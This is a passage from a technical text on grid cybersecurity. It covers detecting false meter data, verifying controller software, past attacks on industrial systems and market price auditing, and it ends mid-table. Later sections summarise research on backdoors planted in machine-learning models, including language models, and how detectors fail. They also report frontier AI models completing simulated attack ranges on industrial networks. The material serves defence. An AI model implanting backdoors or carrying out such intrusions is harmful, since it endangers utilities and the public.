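A pattern check does not depend on how quickly an error grows. Normal grid states vary in only a few ways. In a test on the 14-bus grid, six patterns were enough to describe the normal variation in all 27 unknowns. The check raises an alarm when an estimate fits these patterns poorly. The normal states in this test came from a synthetic model of demand, so real demand might produce more false alarms. A real emergency may also break the usual patterns, so the check could flag accurate measurements when operators most need them.

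Learned anomaly detectors apply the same idea with a more flexible model. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes the common design. Developers train a model on records of normal operation to predict the next readings, and the detector raises an alarm if the total prediction error exceeds a threshold. Training this way requires no examples of attacks, which are rare and may not resemble future ones. Other detectors learn from labelled attacks.

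### What recent detectors catch

Hoque and colleagues tested several detectors on real control-network traffic and on simulated grids.

| Test data and type of false data | Detector | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic, blocked or replayed messages | Learned, from message headers | 98% and 87% | 2.4% of two-minute windows |
| Real traffic, altered values | Learned, from message headers | 11–35% | 2.4% of two-minute windows |
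| Simulated 14-bus grid, inconsistent values | Learned, from residuals | 99% | 6% of snapshots |
| Simulated 14-bus grid, consistent values | Learned, from residuals | 7% | 6% of snapshots |
| Simulated 118-bus grid, gradual errors | Forecast check | 14–100% | 6.7% of 40-step runs |
| Simulated 118-bus grid, gradual errors | Pattern check | 48–100% | 1.1% of 40-step runs |

The results depend mostly on what information the detector receives. A detector that reads only message headers can't detect an altered value, because the value is inside the message. Residuals expose false values only when they are inconsistent. When they are consistent, the detection rate is 7 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate. A more complex model given the same inputs would miss the same false values.

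The lower detection rates in the last two rows are for the slowest errors. The pattern check's false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one alarm in 90 normal runs.

Scores also depend on how researchers divide their data. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,529 half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements, each labelled as normal or as one of five attacks. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. When they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test data, the score was 0.96. When they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, as a utility would have to, it averaged 0.88. Shuffling puts near-copies of the test windows into the training data. The scores of four other kinds of model fell by 0.05 to 0.12 in the same comparison.

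Performance fell much further when a simulated attacker adapted to a detector on the 14-bus grid. In one such test, the detector caught only 26 per cent of the false data. Retraining it on similar cases raised this to 53 per cent.

### Why most alarms are false

Detectors check the grid constantly, but attacks are rare. If p is the share of time windows that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

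share of alarms that are real = p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

The detector of real traffic has a false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent. Hoque and colleagues calculate that this means about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and they do not claim that a control room could accept that many. Over a year's 262,800 two-minute windows, it means about 6,300. If there is one hour-long attack a year, it spans 30 windows. If the detector catches 98 per cent of those windows, it raises 29 real alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 is real. If the attack alters values and the detection rate is 11 per cent, the detector raises about three real alarms alongside the 6,300 false ones.

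Even in the better case, the false-alarm rate would have to be roughly 200 times lower, about 0.011 per cent, for half the alarms to be real. Raising the detection rate from 98 to 100 per cent would add less than one real alarm.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer networks. Its example is a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion must raise false alarms on no more than about one in 100,000 records. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but concluded from studies of industrial plants that most operators would stop trusting a detector before half its alarms were false.

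One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the 6,300 false alarms to about four a year. The rule would still catch almost every attack that the detector flags in 98 per cent of windows, though at least six minutes after the attack began. For hour-long attacks that the detector flags in only 11 per cent of windows, it would catch fewer than 4 per cent.

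False alarms are also rarely independent. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports a simulation in which radio disturbance on a wireless link made message timing variable enough to trigger detectors that expect messages at regular intervals. Such a disturbance could last for hours and produce hundreds of consecutive false alarms.

Utilities can instead combine different detectors. Wolsing (2026) reports in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* that combinations improved detection and reduced false alarms. On the 118-bus grid, however, the forecast and pattern checks together caught 40 per cent of the slowest errors, fewer than the pattern check alone.

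### Relying on a detector that nobody can read

A black-box detector is less dangerous than a black-box controller as long as it only raises alarms. Engineers can measure how often it is right on recorded attacks, and a false alarm wastes staff time but doesn't move any equipment. The main difficulty is finding the faulty sensor among hundreds after an alarm.

Developers can use post-hoc explanations to rank the sensors most likely to have been manipulated. In an earlier evaluation, researchers located eight of ten attacks on a water treatment plant by looking at the readings with the largest prediction errors. Fung and colleagues compared ranking by prediction error with eight explanation methods on 156 manipulations from three datasets, two from real water systems and one from a simulated chemical plant. Ranking by prediction error did much worse than the earlier evaluation suggested. The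 explanation methods did better, but only when applied to data from the start of the anomaly. Detectors often raise the alarm much later, by which time the disturbance may have spread to other sensors. Combining several methods worked best.

More recent results are still uneven. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports on 36 attacks on the same water treatment plant. For 14 of them, the method's top three candidate causes included none of the components the attacker had manipulated.

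Explanations can be more useful to developers than to operators. Hoque and colleagues call their forest interpretable, but it has 300 trees and they explain it post hoc with Shapley values. The Shapley values showed that the detector relied most on the number and total length of messages. Because the dataset's creators had recorded each type of attack in a separate session, the detector may have learned to recognise the sessions instead of the attacks. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores on this dataset as an upper bound.

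Engineers can often detect false measurements on a power grid without a black box. Fung and colleagues note that detectors based on physical equations suit grids well and are less likely to need separate explanations. The residual test, for instance, points to a particular meter. Detectors learned from data can also be readable. In *GeCos Replacing Experts* (2025), Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues present GeCo, which builds comprehensible models of normal behaviour from past records. In their tests, it performed as well as rules written by experts. Wolsing's dissertation criticises the field for favouring complex detectors with little justification.

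A black-box detector can be a useful extra check, but it is a poor choice as the only one. It also shouldn't discard readings automatically, because it would then affect the controller's actions without anyone being able to see why.

### What an operator needs from an alarm

In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who protect industrial plants and utilities. AI detectors are uncommon in this work. The interviewees often struggled more with diagnosing alarms than with detecting anomalies, and they had little trust in suppliers' technology. A detector that only flags anomalies adds to the diagnostic work they already find hard.

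For the three meters above, a more useful alarm might be:

```
14:32:10   suspect      meter 3, line 7: 112 MW
           expected     100.5 MW, from meters 1 and 2
           since        14:31:50
           used by      switching controller, 14:32:00
           to confirm   call substation B
```

The operator can see which reading is in doubt, what contradicts it and whether a controller has already acted on it. The suggested call is useful because it doesn't depend on the same data. The start time helps engineers choose which data to investigate and lets the operator look for a cause, such as maintenance at the substation. The software doesn't have to decide whether the cause is an attack or a broken meter, because the operator's immediate response in either case is to stop relying on meter 3.

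### What a readable controller adds

Suppose line 7 has a limit of 120 MW, and a readable controller moves it to another busbar when its loading reaches 0.90, or 108 MW. Meter 3 reads 112 MW, a loading of 0.93, so the controller switches the line if it uses that reading directly. The true flow is probably about 100.5 MW, a loading of 0.84, so the controller should not have switched the line.

An engineer who reads the rule can see immediately that the action depended on this reading, which meter to check, and that a false reading of 107 MW would not have caused the switch. With a neural network, a post-hoc explanation might attribute the action to the wrong sensor, especially if several sensors usually agree. But if the network is auditable, the engineer can replay the decision with 100.5 MW in place of 112 MW and see whether the action changes, so the main benefit of a readable rule is a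 faster investigation.

The controller cannot detect that the 112 MW reading is false. It applied its rule correctly, and its record would look the same if the line really were carrying 112 MW. Engineers can reduce the danger by giving the controller the state estimate instead of a single meter's reading. Even before the software removed meter 3, the estimate would have been 104.3 MW, below the threshold. Errors that pass the residual test would still reach the controller.

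Engineers also have to decide in advance what the controller should do when one of its inputs is in doubt. When a meter shows an overloaded line, waiting is sensible if the reading is wrong but dangerous if it is right. The controller could instead use the remaining meters, or hand the decision to the operator if there is time.

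## Detecting changes to the controller itself

Even with accurate measurements, a controller can take actions that nobody approved if someone has altered a threshold, a model file or its firmware (the basic software built into a device). Operators therefore need to know that the running controller matches the approved version and that the approved version was sound, but most security tools can confirm only the match.

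### Is the running controller the approved one?

The comparison starts from an approved baseline, a stored record of everything that determines the controller's actions. For a learned controller, this includes the weights, the code that runs them, the firmware, the safety filter's limits and the numbers that convert raw readings into inputs. Suppose the code divides the flow on a line by its limit of 100 MW. If someone changes the limit in the code to 120 MW, a flow of 96 MW appears as a loading of 0.80 instead of 0.96. The controller then does nothing, and comparing only the weights would not reveal the change.

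Engineers compare files with a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed to resist deliberate forgery. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct another file with the same number. But an intruder who can replace both the file and the stored reference hash can hide the change, so the operator should keep the reference on a separate system.

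A digital signature adds proof of who approved the file. The supplier or utility signs the hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the file. This keeps out files from anyone who doesn't have the private key. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the device can install it unless it is set to reject earlier versions. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but the file may already have had faults at that point.

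Software on a compromised computer can report the approved hash regardless of what is running. Attestation by hardware gets round this with a separate security chip. As the device starts, it hashes each component before running it, and the chip combines the hashes in a register:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

where H is the hash function. Software can add to the register but can't overwrite it, so a changed component leads to a different final value. The operator's server then sends a random number, and the chip returns it together with the register's value, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old answer. Attestation at start-up misses any change that someone makes in memory later, and it covers the model's weights only if engineers have included them among the components. Many older grid devices have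 no such chip.

Operators also need to know when a change happened and who made it. One way to protect a change log is to let each entry's hash depend on the one before:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry n)

If someone edits a log entry, the hashes of that entry and all later ones no longer match. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to another organisation or to storage that does not allow overwriting. The operator can use the saved hashes to detect a rewritten log, but needs a second copy of the entries to recover them if they are erased.

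A replay test checks the controller's behaviour instead of its files. Suppose engineers keep 2,000 recorded grid conditions with the correct action for each. Every night they run the controller on all of them and compare its actions with the correct ones, allowing for tiny rounding differences. This can reveal faults outside the baseline, such as a failing processor, but it can miss a change that affects few conditions. If the 2,000 conditions are independent, the test will almost certainly catch a change that affects one condition in 100, but it has a 98 per cent chance of missing one that affects one in 100,000. The engineers also have to run the test on the device in the substation, since testing a copy in the office can't detect changes to that device.

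### What gave past tampering away

In past attacks on industrial equipment, people often noticed the effects first and found the altered software much later.

Stuxnet, malware that altered controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, went unnoticed for at least a year. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a report from the security company Symantec, traces it back to June 2009. An antivirus firm in Belarus found it in June 2010, on Windows computers and not on the controllers. Symantec later identified a version from 2007. Some of Stuxnet's files had valid signatures made with keys stolen from two companies. It also hid the altered code from engineers who inspected the controllers with their usual software, so only a check that didn't rely on that software could have revealed the change.

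On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies to cut off about 225,000 customers. A US government alert from February 2016, based on interviews with the companies' staff, reports that the intruders also corrupted the firmware of communication devices at substations. Although the outage was obvious at once, Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) estimate in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* that the intruders had already been in the networks for more than six months.

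On 17 December 2016, part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour after an attack on a transmission substation. Six months later, Cherepanov's *Win32/Industroyer*, an analysis published by the security company ESET, identified the malware probably responsible. In both this attack and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, breakers opened in response to valid commands from an unauthorized sender. The breakers' own software could have passed every hash check, so operators also have to control and record who sends commands.

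The attacks on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 directly tested signature checks. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms. At most of these farms, intruders installed corrupted firmware on the controllers that link the farm to the grid company. The grid companies lost communication with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

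Some of these controllers could verify firmware signatures, but nobody had switched the check on. Switching it on might not have been enough, because the check had a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later version. The corrupted firmware also carried a version number that none of the sites used, so comparing it with an inventory would have exposed it, though perhaps only after the controllers had begun to fail.

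Intruders had changed settings on some control computers on 8 December, three weeks before the attack. Comparing those computers with an approved baseline could have revealed the change in time to serve as a warning. Many devices still had their default passwords, which US agencies advise operators to change immediately and to make suppliers change too, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

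A second incident that day took much longer to explain. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* concerns a heat-and-power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. Its steam turbine shut down in the morning. The company assumed that a contractor working on the site had made a mistake, and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska treated the event as a possible attack because it knew about the others.

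The plant's operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the intruder was still in the network. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The intruder had also disabled the device used to enter the network, so analysts could get no data from it. They needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack, partly from the mobile network operator's records. CERT Polska (2026) published the findings in August. If the controllers had been sending their logs to another system, the operators could have restored the controllers just as quickly without losing the evidence.

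Hashes and signatures can't detect extra hardware. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, and undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Inverters convert a panel's direct current for the grid, and an undocumented communication device could let someone bypass the owner's firewall. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The report is weaker evidence than the Polish investigation, and an undocumented part may have an innocent purpose. Finding one requires physical inspection or a search for unexpected radio signals.

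### AI systems on simulated industrial networks

Investigators had months to study these attacks, but defenders may have much less time to stop one that AI carries out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to reach a set goal. Its "Cooling Tower" range represents a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

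In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete the Cooling Tower range. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so the result gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version had become the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In both tests, the model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders.

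A later AISI range had stronger defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Despite its name, "Zero Energy", the range represents a commercial research company and has no industrial equipment. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no one responded to alarms, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

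The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models' ability to attack real industrial devices in an isolated laboratory set up like a factory. The models achieved all eight attack goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. It mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions. Security tools slowed the models but did not stop them. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in the result.

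At the second Polish plant, the intruder was exploring the network more than a week before the turbine stopped, so staff who reviewed the logs daily would have had several chances to notice. Daily review would be too slow to catch an attack that took 16 minutes, so devices would have to refuse unsigned firmware and unexpected connections automatically.

Attackers can do damage without AI. Help Net Security reports that attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days in the six months before October 2026. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) adds that US agencies have been tracking attacks on programmable controllers in the energy and water sectors since at least March.

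### Judging a change in a tree and in a network

When a check finds a difference, someone has to decide whether it matters. The small tree shown earlier does nothing as long as line 7's loading is below 0.90. A comparison of two versions might show:

```
approved   line 7 loading below 0.90?
running    line 7 loading below 0.99?
```

An engineer can see that the controller now waits until the line is almost at capacity before acting. The two versions act differently only when the loading is between 0.90 and 0.99, and the engineer can judge whether that difference is acceptable without running either version.

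For a neural network, the same comparison might show that weight 31,402 has changed from 0.4127 to 0.4391. The engineer would know that the file has changed but not what the controller will do differently. The network that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled has 65,536 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and the effect of each depends on the others.

Engineers can still compare how the networks behave. They run both versions on the same recorded conditions and examine every case in which the outputs differ. They can also define

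D(x) = f_new(x) − f_old(x)

where f_old(x) and f_new(x) are the outputs of the two versions for input x. If both networks consist of ReLUs, D is itself a network of ReLUs, so the verification methods described earlier can bound it. For a battery controller, a bound of 2 MW would prove that no input in the stated range changes the output by more than that. Engineers could accept such a change without knowing what any weight does. The method has the same limits on size as other verification, and a bound of 40 MW would leave them to find out whether the larger changes are improvements.

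The tree's advantage is greatest when someone has edited it by hand. Refitting it to slightly different data can change the top test and everything below it, which makes comparing two 199-node trees line by line slow. Additive models should be easier to compare because engineers can plot the old and new curves for each input together.

### When every update is legitimate

Some models need frequent retraining because prices, weather and demand patterns change. If a battery's bidding model is retrained on the latest prices every night, its hash changes each time. An auditor can then use the hash to check that the battery is running the model trained last night, but not that the training was done correctly.

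The owner can approve the training process instead of each model. The baseline then consists of the training code, the rules for selecting data, the random numbers and the tests that every new version must pass. The system signs a version only after it has passed, and records which data it came from. An auditor can repeat the training and should get a file with the same hash, provided that the software performs its calculations in the same order each time. (Parallel processors often don't, and the rounding differences then produce slightly different weights.)

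Comparing each version of the controller only with the previous one allows a slow drift. Suppose a battery discharges 20 MW in one recorded condition, and the system accepts any nightly update that changes this by no more than 1 MW. After 30 nights, the battery could be discharging 50 MW in the same condition without the system having rejected any update. The owner should therefore also compare each version with the last one that engineers examined thoroughly, and have them examine the new version when the total change exceeds a set amount.

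The training data need protection too. An undetected false measurement can enter the next training set and affect the controller even after someone has repaired the meter. Market data are harder to protect because they include competitors' bids. A company that knows how a rival's model learns could, in principle, train it to make poor decisions by choosing its own bids carefully, without falsifying any records.

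The simplest remedy is to retrain less of the system. A battery's owner can retrain only the price-forecasting model each night and use a written rule to turn its forecasts into bids. An altered forecast can still cause losses, but the rule and its limits stay fixed, and the owner can check the forecast against actual prices the next day. The owner gives up any extra profit that a fully learned bidding policy would have earned.

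### Behaviour hidden before approval

All these comparisons assume that the approved model is sound. But it may contain a backdoor (or trojan), behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can implant a backdoor that no feasible test will find.

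A utility that buys a trained controller therefore can't rule out a backdoor from a dishonest supplier by testing alone, however many tests it runs. The proof is not evidence that such backdoors are common. Where the buyer can inspect the whole model, the proof covers only certain simple kinds of network.

One alternative is to check the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss how a supplier could prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, using random numbers that the customer provides or can verify. This is expensive and suits a supplier that only rents out computing power. It is much harder if the utility also relies on the supplier to design the procedure, as most utilities probably would.

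Training data from outside can also plant a backdoor in a model through false labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when a backdoor enters only this way, a defender with full access to the model can work out the rule that triggers it, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. A utility is unlikely to have examples of the trigger unless the backdoor has already caused an incident. Even so, the result is a reason to worry more about who trains the model than about any single source of data, because the trainer can use methods the proof doesn't cover.

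The broadest survey of detection comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the programme's two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, and is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off a hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

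The detectors often failed to generalise. In one round on language models, the best four detectors separated tampered models from clean ones perfectly, but their results varied widely on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round, the same kind of change in the models made little difference. Clean models can also learn accidental shortcuts, as the husky classifier did with snow, and detectors may mistake these for sabotage. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

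One of the programme's more successful methods used distillation. It trained several student models to imitate the suspect model and compared them with it statistically, since a tampered model tends to differ from its students in ways that a clean one doesn't. Distilling a controller into a readable tree might remove a backdoor for a similar reason. If the trigger never occurs in the recorded states, the tree has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from. If it does occur, the behaviour may show up as a strange branch that an engineer can question. No study described here has tested this on a grid controller.

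Work from later in 2026 has not settled the question, and most of it concerns language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights without running the model. The method failed on all 16 models when the attacker had prepared for it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind another published scanner, which lets a model generate text freely to see whether the trigger appears. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the hidden behaviour.

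*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effects of backdoors in controllers trained by reinforcement learning, instead of their triggers. During operation, it monitors the controller's choice of actions for unusual shifts and suppresses suspicious actions. It outperformed earlier defences on standard benchmarks. A grid is a harder setting because emergencies also call for unusual actions, and suppressing a correct action could make an emergency worse.

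A safety filter would cut an excessive battery discharge to the permitted level whether the controller proposed it because of a backdoor, bad training data or an ordinary error. The utility should build the filter itself or get it from someone other than the controller's supplier, because a dishonest supplier could tamper with both. The filter would still let through harmful actions that stay within its limits, such as emptying a battery an hour before the evening peak.

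## How market prices are computed and checked

Batteries and power plants respond to market prices, so a wrong price can misdirect them even if every meter and controller works correctly. Prices are easier to check than a neural network's actions because anyone with the inputs can rerun the optimisation that sets them.

### Two plants and one line

Suppose plant A offers up to 200 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 100 MW at €50. All 150 MW of demand is at B, and the line from A to B can carry 100 MW. If a and b are the outputs of the two plants, market clearing solves

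minimise 20a + 50b, subject to a + b = 150 and a ≤ 100

A produces 100 MW and B the other 50 MW, at a total cost of €4,500 an hour.

The locational marginal price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at a given point. At A, plant A would supply it for €20. At B, plant B would have to supply it for €50 because the line is full. One more megawatt of line capacity would let plant A replace a megawatt from plant B, which would save €30 an hour. The solver finds the two prices and the €30 saving, called dual values, along with the schedule.

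On a larger grid, extra demand at one point can add to the flow on many lines. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grids for training controllers, computes prices with a formula equivalent to

price at n = λ + Σ h_ℓn μ_ℓ

where λ is the price at a reference point, h_ℓn is the flow that one more megawatt of demand at n adds to line ℓ, and μ_ℓ is the saving from one more megawatt of capacity on that line. With A as the reference point, the price at B is 20 + 1 × 30 = €50.

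Each price can therefore be explained. A factory owner at B can see that power costs €30 more there than at A because the line is full and the next megawatt has to come from plant B. The payments also add up. Customers pay €7,500 an hour, of which plant A receives €2,000 and plant B €2,500. The remaining €3,000 is the congestion income, which equals the line's 100 MW times the €30 price difference.

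An auditor can confirm that the schedule is the cheapest without solving the problem again. For any set of prices, no schedule can cost less than

customers' payments − congestion income − the most that the plants could earn at those prices

Here neither plant could make a profit, so the lower bound is 7,500 − 3,000 − 0 = €4,500. The schedule costs exactly €4,500, so no cheaper one exists. An auditor with all the inputs can also change a bid and clear the market again, which is one way to test a bidder's conduct.

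### Start-up costs and near-optimal schedules

Prices fully explain a schedule only if plants can produce any amount up to their limit at the price they bid, but many plants also cost money to start. Programs often handle these costs in two stages, as in the simulated market of *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026). The program first chooses which plants run, then keeps those choices fixed, drops the start-up costs and computes the prices.

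Suppose cheap plants supply 4,900 of the 5,000 MW that customers need, and either plant C or plant D can supply the other 100 MW. C costs €1,000 to start and €30 per megawatt-hour to run. D costs nothing to start and €40.10 per megawatt-hour to run. Running C for one hour would cost €4,000 and running D would cost €4,010, so C runs and the market price is €30 per megawatt-hour. C receives €3,000, so it loses €1,000. System operators in the United States cover such losses with separate payments, called uplift, which do not appear in the price.

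A solver making many on-or-off decisions usually stops once its schedule is within a set tolerance of the best possible cost. A difference of €10 can easily fall within that tolerance, so the solver might choose D. The price would then be €40.10, and customers would pay €50,500 more for the hour. Two people could therefore clear this market correctly and get different prices. To reproduce the official result, an auditor needs the solver's version and settings as well as the bids.

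### Bids that the price would have paid

A single algorithm, EUPHEMIA, sets day-ahead prices for most of the European Union. According to the software company N-SIDE, the market traded 1,840 terawatt-hours in 2024. Europe mostly has one price per zone, often a whole country, instead of one for each point on the grid.

Sellers can submit block bids, which cover several hours and which the algorithm must often accept in full or not at all. Suppose a zone needs 150 MW. Divisible bids offer 100 MW at €20 and another 100 MW at €50, and a block offers exactly 80 MW at €35. There are two possible outcomes for each hour:

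| | Block accepted | Block rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 70 MW at €20, 80 MW at €35 | 100 MW at €20, 50 MW at €50 |
| Total cost | €4,200 | €4,500 |
| Price | €20 | €50 |
| Result for the block's owner | loses €1,200 | misses a profit of €1,200 |

Accepting the block is cheaper, but its owner would have to sell at a loss. Europe's rules don't allow this, so the algorithm rejects the block. The owner then sees that a bid of €35 was rejected even though the price was €50, which is called a paradoxically rejected bid. It was rejected because accepting it would have lowered the price to €20, but the owner can verify this only with the other bids.

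PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024), from the power exchanges behind the algorithm, explains how the algorithm reaches such results. The algorithm first ignores the all-or-nothing condition, which gives an upper limit on the economic surplus (the gains of buyers and sellers plus the congestion income). It then picks a block that this solution accepts only in part, and creates two versions of the problem, one accepting the block and one rejecting it. It repeats this until it finds a selection in which no all-or-nothing block is partly accepted. A separate step looks for prices at which no accepted block loses money. If there are none, the algorithm adds a constraint that rules out the selection and continues searching.

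*Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* (Hübner, 2025) measures how often prices alone explain every acceptance and rejection of a bid, using bids submitted to the exchange EPEX SPOT in nine countries on 281 days in 2023. Prices do so when the lost opportunity cost is zero. This cost is the extra profit that bidders could have made at the published prices if they had been free to choose how much to trade.

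| Country | Blocks' share of bid volume | Days with zero lost opportunity cost | Median daily cost | Highest daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.1% | 279 | €0 | €280 |
| Austria | 6.7% | 239 | €0 | €45,640 |
| France | 18.4% | 46 | €1,280 | €294,470 |
| Germany | 19.4% | 37 | €840 | €106,710 |
| Great Britain | 36.4% | 15 | €150 | €9,390 |

Prices could have explained every result across the whole coupled market on at most two of the 281 days. The costs were usually small for markets of this size, though a few bidders may have borne most of them. Britain had the fewest days with zero cost, but its highest cost was low, possibly because the algorithm could accept as little as 1 per cent of most British blocks, which made them almost divisible.

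### What outsiders can recompute

Bids reveal companies' costs and strategies, so exchanges usually publish only totals. PCR PXs describe anonymised supply and demand curves that add up all the bids for a period. An outsider can compare the official price with such curves, but can't tell from them whether the exchange left out a bid or why the algorithm rejected a particular block bid.

Even Hübner, who had access to individual bids, took each country's imports and exports from EUPHEMIA's own results. The analysis therefore tests whether prices fit the bids within a country, but not whether the flows between countries were correct. A full check would need every exchange's bids and the system operators' network limits, which a regulator is much more likely to obtain than a trader.

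The calculation must also be repeatable. The public description lists multithreading (running parts of the calculation in parallel) and local search as reasons two runs may differ, and includes a remedy for each.

### The partial decoupling of June 2024

A market can fail even when its optimisation works. On the morning of 25 June 2024, EPEX SPOT upgraded its auction trading system, and customers lost access at 10:08. According to EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024), staff switched off the new feature, but a connection problem then left the system too slow for customers to use.

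The exchanges postponed the noon deadline for bids by 20 minutes, but the fault continued. At 13:05 they had to go ahead without EPEX SPOT's bids, a step they call partial decoupling. EUPHEMIA cleared the remaining bids in 19 minutes, and the exchanges confirmed the results at 14:09. EPEX SPOT held separate auctions for six zones, including Germany and France, and published the results at 15:06. The Nordic and Baltic countries held a joint auction of their own, with results at 17:40.

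Germany, Austria and France had two very different prices for the same hours. The coupled auction had all the available cross-border capacity, leaving none for EPEX SPOT's auctions, and a lack of such capacity can exaggerate price peaks. EPEX SPOT said its prices correctly reflected the bids it received. Recomputing either auction would probably have confirmed its prices, because the problem was which bids and how much capacity each auction had. The futures exchange EEX (2024) reviewed whether the prices were suitable for settling its contracts.

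Some media outlets wrongly blamed a power cut, relying on a notice from 2011, as EPEX SPOT's *Rectification following false news reports* (2024) pointed out. A month after the incident, the exchanges and system operators published a joint report with a minute-by-minute timeline (SDAC, 2024), which shows that faulty messages made the disruption worse. The first warning left out some Nordic trading areas, and another message, sent to the office that runs emergency auctions of cross-border capacity, listed the wrong lines. The office published its first results at 13:27, two minutes after the coupled auction had stopped accepting revised bids. System operators paid about €990,000 in compensation to holders of long-term rights to cross-border capacity.

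EPEX SPOT fixed the original fault and improved customers' connections to the system. The exchanges and system operators revised some of their messaging procedures and planned to make staff more familiar with decoupling. Neither public account identifies the error in the upgrade or explains why the connection problem outlasted it, so an outsider can't judge whether the repair was adequate.

This was the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 daily sessions. Later incidents also involved the systems around the optimisation. MCSC's *Update on SDAC and SIDC* (2025) reports that results came an hour late on 7 October 2025 because one exchange's trading system received unexpected negative volumes. SIDC, the body that runs the intraday auctions, reported that in January 2026 the Spanish system operator's security analysis took too long for one of them.

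### Replacing the solver with a learned model

Neural networks can predict a schedule in milliseconds, but they may be badly wrong in rare cases. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, cite earlier work in which the predicted schedules cost less than 1 per cent more than the best ones on average, but over 100 per cent more in the worst cases.

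Their own program uses one network to predict a schedule and another to predict the dual values. It then computes the lower bound described above and compares it with the schedule's cost. In the market with plants A and B, suppose the first network predicts the right schedule but the second predicts a price of €45 at B instead of €50. The bound becomes 6,750 − 2,500 = €4,250, which is €250 below the schedule's cost, a gap of 5.9 per cent of the bound. If the user allows a gap of at most 2 per cent, the program discards the prediction and calls a conventional solver.

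Klamkin and colleagues tested the program on models of the European grid, with 240,000 demand scenarios for each. On the largest grid, with 9,241 buses, the version trained for a gap of 1 per cent had these results:

| Largest gap allowed | Speed compared with a conventional solver |
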